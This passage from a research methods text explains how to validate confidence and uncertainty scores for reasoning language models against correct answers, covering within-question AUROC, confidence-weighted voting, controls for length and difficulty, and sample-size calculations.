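Using a score to select answers can also change the distribution. People often sample many answers and keep the one with the highest confidence, which favours wrong answers that happen to score well. When Balaji kept the highest-scoring of 32 answers, the error rate among accepted answers rose to 1.12–1.52 times the target in three of the four cases where the procedure produced thresholds.

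Trained confidence has the same weakness. Damani and colleagues' model, trained on HotpotQA with the combined reward, got 91% of CommonsenseQA's everyday questions right, with an ECE of 0.30. Overconfidence could account for at most about 9 points of that error, so most of it was underconfidence. On SimpleQA, the model got 12% right and had an ECE of 0.34, which must be mostly overconfidence. If nearly all the error was in one direction on each set, its average confidence was about 61% on CommonsenseQA and 46% on SimpleQA, a difference of 15 points when accuracy differed by 79.

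The model trained only on correctness had a better ECE on CommonsenseQA, 0.09, but only because its nearly constant high confidence suits easy questions.

### When the label ignores the reasoning

The combined reward depends only on the stated confidence and whether the answer is right. A model that reaches the correct answer, 28, by writing 18 + 11 = 28 earns the full reward if its confidence is 1. If it notices the error and lowers its confidence to 0.6, it earns 0.84. As with ChainUQ, a flaw lowers the confidence only as far as such flaws predict wrong answers. The same applies to Balaji's thresholds, because a chain is counted as correct whenever its final answer matches the reference.

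The reward doesn't check the model's reasons for doubt either. In one of Damani and colleagues' examples, the model had to work out how many different films five friends saw. It added up their totals, subtracted the repeats of films all five saw, and got 71. It wrongly claimed that this also accounted for films that smaller groups had watched together, so it missed the correct answer, 63. In its uncertainty analysis, it overlooked this mistake and attributed its doubt to an ambiguous phrase in the question. Its stated confidence of 0.6 earned a larger reward than a higher confidence would have, even though its reason for doubt was wrong.

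Damani and colleagues tested whether these analyses contain useful information by training classifiers to predict correctness from the model's text, with its stated confidence removed. Small classifiers were better calibrated when the text included an analysis, but a classifier with 7 billion parameters did about equally well without one. The model itself was also better calibrated when it wrote the analyses, with an ECE on HotpotQA of 0.03, compared with 0.09 when it had to skip them. Writing an analysis can therefore improve the confidence estimate, but a useful analysis can still give the wrong reason for doubt.

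A final answer can also be labeled wrong when the reasoning behind it was good. After training on mathematics, one version of the model often found the right answer to a question on another subject but then gave an unrelated number as its final answer. Adding a warning about this to the prompt raised its average accuracy on other subjects from 43.8% to 49.8%.

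## What would a sound validation against correct answers involve?

A sound validation would compare right and wrong answers to the same question, because an uncertainty score that only detects hard questions can look good when answers to many questions are pooled. It would also test whether uncertainty in the reasoning improves on simpler signals, such as confidence in the answer and the length of the reasoning. Precise results require a few hundred wrong answers, which rules out most easy benchmarks. The design below is for one reasoning model, and each step guards against a particular fault.

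### Stating the claim

Researchers should first write down whether the estimate concerns the question, a particular answer or the reasoning steps. They should check an estimate about the question against the model's success rate on it, one about an answer against the answer key, and one about the steps against step labels. If they don't specify what the estimate concerns, they can present success on one of these checks as success on another.

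Results for final answers and for individual reasoning steps can differ greatly. In *Pinocchio*, a small model trained to predict whether other models' responses were right had an AUROC of 0.863 for final answers but only 0.53 for individual steps.

Researchers should also choose the labelling rule, the main measure and the smallest result they would count as useful before they see any data. Otherwise they can try several versions and keep the one that looks best.

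### Collecting and labelling the chains

Suppose researchers choose 1,300 questions, 300 for fitting and 1,000 for testing, and have the model write 16 reasoning chains for each. For each question, they use eight chains only to measure how often the model answers correctly, and the other eight to test the uncertainty estimate.

Using the same eight chains for both purposes would leak the labels into the measure of difficulty. Leaving out one chain at a time doesn't fix this. If five of the eight are right, each right chain has four right answers among the other seven (57%), while each wrong chain has five (71%). A classifier could learn to spot wrong answers from that difference alone.

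A program can label all the final answers if researchers first extract them from the reasoning chains and check the answer key. These two steps avoid most of the bias from wrong labels and chain length. Labeling individual steps takes expert time, so experts label only a random subset of the chains. Two experts should label each of these chains independently, without seeing the uncertainty estimate or the reference answer. The study should report how often they agree, since annotators often disagree about which step is false.

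All the chains for one question must go on the same side of the split between fitting and testing. Otherwise, a trained predictor can memorise how often the model got a question right and use that to score the test chains. The same rule applies to anything else researchers tune, such as a threshold or recalibration curve. *Pinocchio* goes further by leaving whole benchmarks out of training, which barely changed the AUROC (0.875, compared with 0.877 on benchmarks used in training).

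A predictor that uses only the question's wording is a useful baseline. *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (2026) used probes on hidden states to predict how much a model's answers would vary. In 9 of 11 tests on factual questions, the probe from the earliest layer with a signal did no better than a baseline that used only the words in the prompt. *Temporal Predictors of Outcome in Reasoning Language Models* (2025) reports a probe with an AUROC of 0.84 after four tokens of reasoning. Four tokens contain almost no reasoning, so the probe must have been using information about the question.

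### Separating hard questions from wrong answers

The table shows two invented confidence scores for each of ten chains. The model answers the peaches problem correctly in four of five chains and a harder problem correctly in one of five.

| Question | Answer | Chains | Score A | Score B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peaches | Right | 4 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Peaches | Wrong | 1 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Harder problem | Right | 1 | 0.2 | 0.9 |
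| Harder problem | Wrong | 4 | 0.2 | 0.6 |

Score A is perfectly calibrated, because 80% of the answers with a score of 0.8 are right and 20% of those with 0.2 are. Its AUROC is 0.80 when all ten chains are pooled. But it gives every chain for a question the same value, so it can't be used to choose between the answers 28 and 6. Score B always ranks the right answer above the wrong ones for the same question, yet its pooled AUROC is only 0.36.

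Discrimination within a question uses only pairs of chains that answer the same question:

within-question AUROC = (pairs where the right answer scores higher + ½ × ties) / (all right–wrong pairs from the same question)

There are eight such pairs in the example. They are all ties for score A, which gets 0.5, and score B gets 1.

Pooling hides this difference because most right–wrong pairs come from different questions, and their share grows with the number of questions. In *Certainty Is Not Just Correctness*, Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested five reasoning models on AIME and GPQA-Diamond, with 512 responses per question, and found that about 99% of right–wrong pairs came from different questions. One of their scores was the logit gap, the difference in log-probability between the most likely token and the twentieth most likely, averaged over the response. Its pooled AUROC was 0.799,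 but it ranked only 58.3% of same-question pairs correctly.

The within-question measure excludes questions that the model always gets right or always gets wrong. In Zhou and colleagues' study, only 865 of the 1,290 combinations of model and question had both right and wrong answers. This exclusion explains part of the difference between the within-question and between-question results. The logit gap ranked the question with the higher success rate first 74% of the time across all combinations but 67% across the 865, which was no longer clearly different from its within-question AUROC. A study should therefore report both measures on the questions with mixed answers, and the between-question measure on the full set as well.

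A well-calibrated estimate can still be poor at distinguishing right from wrong answers to the same question. Xi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence*, trained a probe to predict whether answers to factual questions were right. For Qwen3-14B, the probe's expected calibration error (ECE) on TriviaQA was 0.015, compared with 0.178 for the model's stated confidence. But the probe's average within-question AUROC was only 0.65, and picking the answer with the highest probe score was about as accurate as a majority vote.

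#### Confidence-weighted voting

Choosing among several answers to one question depends on within-question discrimination. *Confidence Improves Self-Consistency in LLMs* (Taubenfeld, Sheffer and colleagues, 2025) replaces the usual majority vote with a weighted one. Each reasoning chain gets a weight proportional to e^(c/T), where c is its confidence, and the answer with the largest total weight wins. Suppose three chains answer 6 with a confidence of 0.5, and two answer 28 with a confidence of 0.9. With T = 0.5, the totals are 8.2 for 6 and 12.1 for 28, so 28 wins. Raising T reduces the effect of confidence, and with a very large T the chains count almost equally and 6 wins.

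They tested nine models without reasoning training on four sets of questions. The last column shows how many fewer chains a weighted vote of ten needed than a majority vote with the same accuracy:

| Confidence method | ECE after rescaling | Same-question pairs ranked correctly | Chains saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated, 0 or 1 | 0.005 | 52.2% | 10% |
| Stated, 0 to 100 | 0.046 | 56.1% | 30% |
| Probability of the response, adjusted for length | 0.090 | 59.0% | 31% |
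| P(True) | 0.030 | 62.3% | 46% |

The best-calibrated method saved the fewest chains, while ranking the four methods by within-question discrimination gave the same order as ranking them by chains saved. With only four methods, the two rankings would match by chance one time in 24, but the result makes sense because a score can be perfectly calibrated, as A is, and still have no effect on a vote.

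Althoubi is more sceptical of weighted voting. None of the 280 combinations of weighting method, model and benchmark beat a majority vote after a correction for multiple tests. The benchmarks had 83 to 500 problems, so the tests could easily have missed gains as small as the 1.1% that Taubenfeld and colleagues report for P(True) with ten chains. But the weighted votes differed from the majority vote only 1.5% of the time, so they could have improved accuracy only slightly.

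Voting accuracy also can't replace a direct measure of discrimination. Zhou and colleagues give an example in which four of five chains reach the same wrong answer. If the right chain has a weight of 2 and the others have a weight of 1, the weights rank the chains perfectly, but the wrong answer still wins the vote 4 to 2.

#### When the answers come from different models

*Pinocchio* includes a within-question test on 397 questions that some models answered correctly and others answered incorrectly, with an AUROC of 0.726. However, the predictor could see which model had written each response, so it could score above 0.5 just by favouring the stronger models.

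A second test partly addresses this problem by swapping in other models' answers while keeping the original model's name. The AUROC was then 0.705, so most of the discrimination didn't depend on the name, although a model's writing style might still reveal its identity. The design here avoids the problem by drawing all the chains from one model.

### Testing whether the reasoning adds anything

A reasoning-based score may predict correct answers only because it tracks something easier to measure. Grünefeld and colleagues got better predictions from uncertainty along the reasoning chain than from uncertainty about the answer, but the two could contain much the same information, so combining them might not improve predictions further.

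To find out, researchers can fit two logistic regressions on the 300 fitting questions. The smaller one predicts whether an answer is right from confidence in the answer, chain length and question difficulty. The larger one adds uncertainty in the reasoning:

log(p / (1 − p)) = b₀ + b₁ × answer confidence + b₂ × log(length) + b₃ × difficulty + b₄ × reasoning uncertainty

Here p is the probability that the answer is right. The main result is how much the larger model improves the AUROC and the Brier score on the 1,000 test questions. A significant b₄ isn't enough, because a large sample can make a tiny gain significant. *The Computational Basis of Confidence in Large Language Models* (2026) illustrates this with a task in which models compared the contrast of images. The size of the contrast difference predicted correct answers with an AUROC of 0.952. Adding the model's confidence raised it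 only to 0.970, but with 63,500 trials, the p-value was below 10⁻³⁰⁰.

The regressions also need enough wrong answers. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026) required at least ten cases of the rarer outcome for each predictor. By that rule, the regressions here would need at least 40 wrong answers, ideally from 40 different questions.

#### Controlling for length

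The smaller model should include chain length because wrong answers tend to have longer chains. Braun and colleagues found that the median chain ending in a wrong answer was 1.33 to 4.79 times as long as the median chain ending in a right one, depending on the benchmark. They point out that comparing chains of similar length is still only observational, so they also lengthened chains without adding information that should change the language model's certainty. Some scores rose and others fell, depending on how each score combined the values along the chain. A score that changes a lot in this test partly measures length.

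Some signals remain informative after an adjustment for response length. In *Beyond Confidence* (2026), models rated their own confidence, effort and other aspects of their performance. After this adjustment, stated confidence increased the share of variation explained (R²) by 0.057 on the standard questions and 0.067 on the hard ones. The models' effort ratings increased it by 0.083 on both.

#### Controlling for difficulty

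Difficulty can be measured with the eight spare chains or by the share of other models that get the question wrong. Bao, Cui and colleagues (2026) used the second measure in *When Does Confidence Reveal Problem Difficulty?* on two sets of competition mathematics problems, including only problems that the model under test had solved. Even among these, semantic entropy had average rank correlations with difficulty of 0.40 and 0.48, and solution length had 0.48 and 0.59. Average token entropy correlated much more weakly, at 0.15 and 0.13.

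A model can be more uncertain on harder problems even when it solves them. False steps are also more common on harder problems, so in a test of step validity, an estimate that tracks only difficulty could seem to detect false steps in solutions that reach the right answer.

Adding difficulty to the regression removes only part of this effect, because any measure of difficulty is imprecise. A success rate estimated from eight chains, for example, can have a standard error as high as 0.18. A reasoning score could then appear to add information only because it is a second rough measure of difficulty.

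Comparing chains for the same question avoids this, since the difficulty is identical. In a regression, researchers can replace the difficulty term with a separate constant for each question. *Humans Disengage, Reasoning Models Persist* (2026) used a similar method for hedging words, accounting for length, the model and the problem. On one set of puzzles, wrong attempts had 0.44 more hedging words per 1,000 characters than right ones (p = 0.0007). Another set showed no clear difference (p = 0.33). These results and Althoubi's negative result on mathematics problems suggest that the value of hedging words depends on the task.

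As with length, whether to include question difficulty in the comparison depends on the claim. Someone deploying a model usually doesn't know how hard a new question is, so a score that identifies hard questions could be very useful to them. For that use, answer confidence and length are the right baselines. Researchers should also include difficulty when they claim that the score detects something in the reasoning itself.

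### Right answers, valid steps and faithful chains

Researchers can use the labelled subset to report results separately for each combination of right or wrong answer and valid or invalid steps. A claim that uncertainty estimates detect invalid steps depends mainly on the right answers with invalid steps, because a method that only detects wrong answers would not help there. More than a few wrong answers with valid steps would suggest errors in the answer key.

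The most direct test compares the uncertainty estimates for sound and flawed reasoning chains that reach the same right answer to the same question. If there are too few such pairs, researchers can compare chains that reach right answers to different questions and adjust for difficulty, but the result will be less convincing.

Taubenfeld and colleagues ran a small study with a similar aim. Two people read 90 responses to multiple-choice questions without knowing the model's confidence or the right answer, and noted anything that made them doubt the reasoning. Half of the low-confidence responses had right answers and half had wrong ones, so that correctness wouldn't explain the result. The readers found warning signs in 67% of the responses with low confidence for their question and 33% of those with high confidence. This is encouraging, but some of the signs weren't false steps. For example,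 one of the main categories was a final answer that wasn't among the options.

A validation should test faithfulness in a separate experiment on the same chains, for example by altering a number in the chain or adding hints to the question. Half of the hints should point to the right answer and half to a wrong one, whereas all the hints in Young's study pointed to a wrong one. The validation should report the results as a separate outcome and make comparisons within questions to control for difficulty.

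### How many questions are enough?

Hanley and McNeil (1982), in *The Meaning and Use of the Area under a Receiver Operating Characteristic*, give a formula for the standard error of an AUROC. If A is the AUROC, and there are n_R right answers and n_W wrong ones,

SE² = [A(1 − A) + (n_R − 1)(Q₁ − A²) + (n_W − 1)(Q₂ − A²)] / (n_R × n_W)

Q₁ is the probability that two random right answers both score higher than a random wrong one, and Q₂ is the probability that one random right answer scores higher than two random wrong ones. Before a study, researchers can approximate them by

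Q₁ = A / (2 − A) and Q₂ = 2A² / (1 + A)

For an AUROC of 0.70, Q₁ is 0.538 and Q₂ is 0.576. With 100 questions and 90% accuracy, there are 90 right answers and 10 wrong ones, so

SE² = (0.21 + 89 × 0.0485 + 9 × 0.0865) / 900 = 0.0059

The standard error is 0.077, and multiplying it by 1.96 gives a 95% interval of about ±0.15. The table gives the same calculation for other studies with one chain per question:

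| Questions | Accuracy | Wrong answers | 95% interval for an AUROC of 0.70 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 90% | 10 | ±0.15 |
| 500 | 95% | 25 | ±0.09 |
| 1,000 | 95% | 50 | ±0.06 |
| 1,000 | 50% | 500 | ±0.03 |

A study with 100 questions, the number in each of Tanneru and colleagues' question sets, could barely distinguish a moderately useful uncertainty score from a random one.

The approximations for Q₁ and Q₂ assume a particular shape for the distribution of scores. Swapping right and wrong answers in the formula should not change a real AUROC, but it widens the first interval to ±0.19 and the third to ±0.08. Planning for the wider intervals is safer.

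Comparing two estimates takes more data. Hanley and McNeil calculated that an 80% chance of detecting a difference between AUROCs of 0.70 and 0.75 requires 652 right and 652 wrong answers for each estimate, assuming separate samples. When both estimates score the same answers, their errors are usually correlated, so fewer answers are enough. *A method of comparing the areas under receiver operating characteristic curves* (1983) gives the correction for that case.

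Right answers with a false step are the scarce cases for testing step validity. Yeadon and colleagues found 24 among 154 right answers, which would give an interval of about ±0.10 around an AUROC of 0.70. Finding 100 at the same rate would take about 640 labelled right answers and would narrow the interval to ±0.05.

#### Benchmarks that are too easy

The number of wrong answers limits the precision of a validation, so even a large benchmark is a poor test if the model answers nearly every question correctly. The four reasoning models in Althoubi's study got about 95% of MATH-500 right, which leaves around 25 wrong answers per model.

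Errors in the answer key also distort results more on easy benchmarks. Suppose a model gets 970 of 1,000 questions right, but the key is wrong for 1% of them. About 10 right answers are then marked wrong along with the 30 wrong ones, so a quarter of the answers marked wrong are right. If the key errors are unrelated to the confidence scores, a true AUROC of 0.80 would be measured as about 0.73. If the model were 50% accurate, the same rate of key errors would lower the measured AUROC by less than 0.01.

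*Pinocchio* mostly uses benchmarks with accuracies between 20% and 80%. Its AUROC was 0.724 on the easy benchmarks, 0.909 on the medium ones and 0.840 on the hard ones, so a single average would depend heavily on the mix of difficulties. Researchers who select questions by difficulty should use a separate set of chains for the selection. They should also report results for the original mix of questions if they want to predict how well the score will work in ordinary use.

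#### Chains from one question are not independent

Ten chains for each of 100 questions produce 1,000 answers, but not as much information as 1,000 separate questions. If the formula treats the answers as independent, the interval at 90% accuracy is ±0.05. But if all ten chains for a question give the same answer and have the same score, the extra nine add no information, and the true interval is still ±0.15. *evalci* (2026), which describes a program for comparing evaluations, cites a similar result from Miller that standard errors can be more than three times as large as those usually reported when they account for repeated samples of the same question.

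The usual remedy is to resample whole questions. A program draws 1,000 questions at random from the 1,000 in the test set, allowing repeats, and keeps all the chains for each question it draws. It then recalculates every result, and repeats all this a few thousand times. The middle 95% of the results gives the interval. To compare two estimates, the program calculates the difference between their results in each repetition. Medical researchers face the same problem when they examine several parts of one patient. *clusteredROC help*, the guide to a program that calculates AUROCs for such data, has an example with 65 arteries from 36 patients.

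Extra chains are worthwhile because they allow comparisons within questions and give a better measure of difficulty, but adding questions is usually a better way to get a precise pooled AUROC.

### What would count as failure?

Researchers should decide in advance what result would count as failure, and distinguish failure from a lack of evidence. Suppose they need a within-question AUROC of at least 0.60 for the score to be worth using. A result of 0.52 ± 0.03 would be a failure, but 0.52 ± 0.15 would be inconclusive because the interval includes 0.60, and they would need to test more questions.

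A score that ranks questions but not the chains for the same question can't support a claim about an individual answer. Researchers can test for this by shuffling the right and wrong labels among each question's chains and recalculating the pooled AUROC many times. Each question keeps its number of right answers, so the shuffled values show how well the score could do by ranking questions alone. If the real AUROC is no higher than most of the shuffled values, researchers should make claims only about the question, not the individual answer. In *Pinocchio*, the real AUROC was higher than every shuffled value.

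A claim that the reasoning adds information fails if the larger regression does no better on the test questions than the smaller one. A claim about the reasoning steps requires the estimate to separate sound chains from flawed ones when both reach the right answer, however well it predicts whether answers are correct.

An AUROC above chance can also come from a score that is almost constant. *Verbal Confidence Saturation in 3-9B Open-Weight Instruction-Tuned LLMs* (2026) set its criteria for a usable score in advance. Every model failed them when stating its confidence as a number, because between 87% and 97% of its responses gave the highest possible confidence. The AUROCs still ranged from 0.527 to 0.683. A study should therefore report how the scores are distributed and how accurate the answers are at the cut-off that would be used in practice.

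Finally, a claim about reasoning models in general needs to be tested on at least two models, because even whether a higher score predicts right or wrong answers can change. Althoubi found that a higher log-probability for Qwen3-8B's answer predicted a right answer with reasoning switched off and a wrong answer with it switched on.

### When there is no answer key

Many real tasks have no answer key, and agreement between chains is not a reliable substitute because chains can agree on a wrong answer. Reasoning makes this more likely. Althoubi compared pairs of wrong answers to the same question from Qwen3-8B on MATH-500. The probability that they matched was 0.38 without reasoning and 0.51 with it, and it rose in all ten comparisons of this kind. Treating the most common answer as correct would also give self-consistency an unfair advantage, because the label and the score would come from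 the same votes.

A better approach is to have experts label a sample of real answers. They can label more of the low-confidence answers, where mistakes are more common, as long as the analysis corrects for this. Suppose a model gives 9,000 high-confidence answers and 1,000 low-confidence ones, and experts check 100 of each. They find 4 mistakes in the high-confidence group and 40 in the low-confidence group. The overall error rate is

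0.9 × 4% + 0.1 × 40% = 7.6%

Ignoring the sampling would give 22%. The same weights apply to the AUROC and the ECE.

Even a small labelled sample can help with calibration. *Pinocchio*'s predictor had ECEs between 0.21 and 0.30 on four models that it hadn't seen in training. Fitting a correction curve to 100 labelled answers from each model lowered the ECEs to between 0.05 and 0.06. The study measured this improvement on the remaining answers, because measuring it on the same 100 would have exaggerated it.

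Some tasks allow a check without a reference answer. Experts can verify the steps of a proof that they couldn't have found themselves, automated tests can check code, and a forecast can be checked after the event. Researchers can also build problems with known answers that resemble the real task, though a score that works on those may not work on the real task. If none of this is possible, they can still report how consistent a model's answers and reasoning are, but they can't say how often a confident answer is right.
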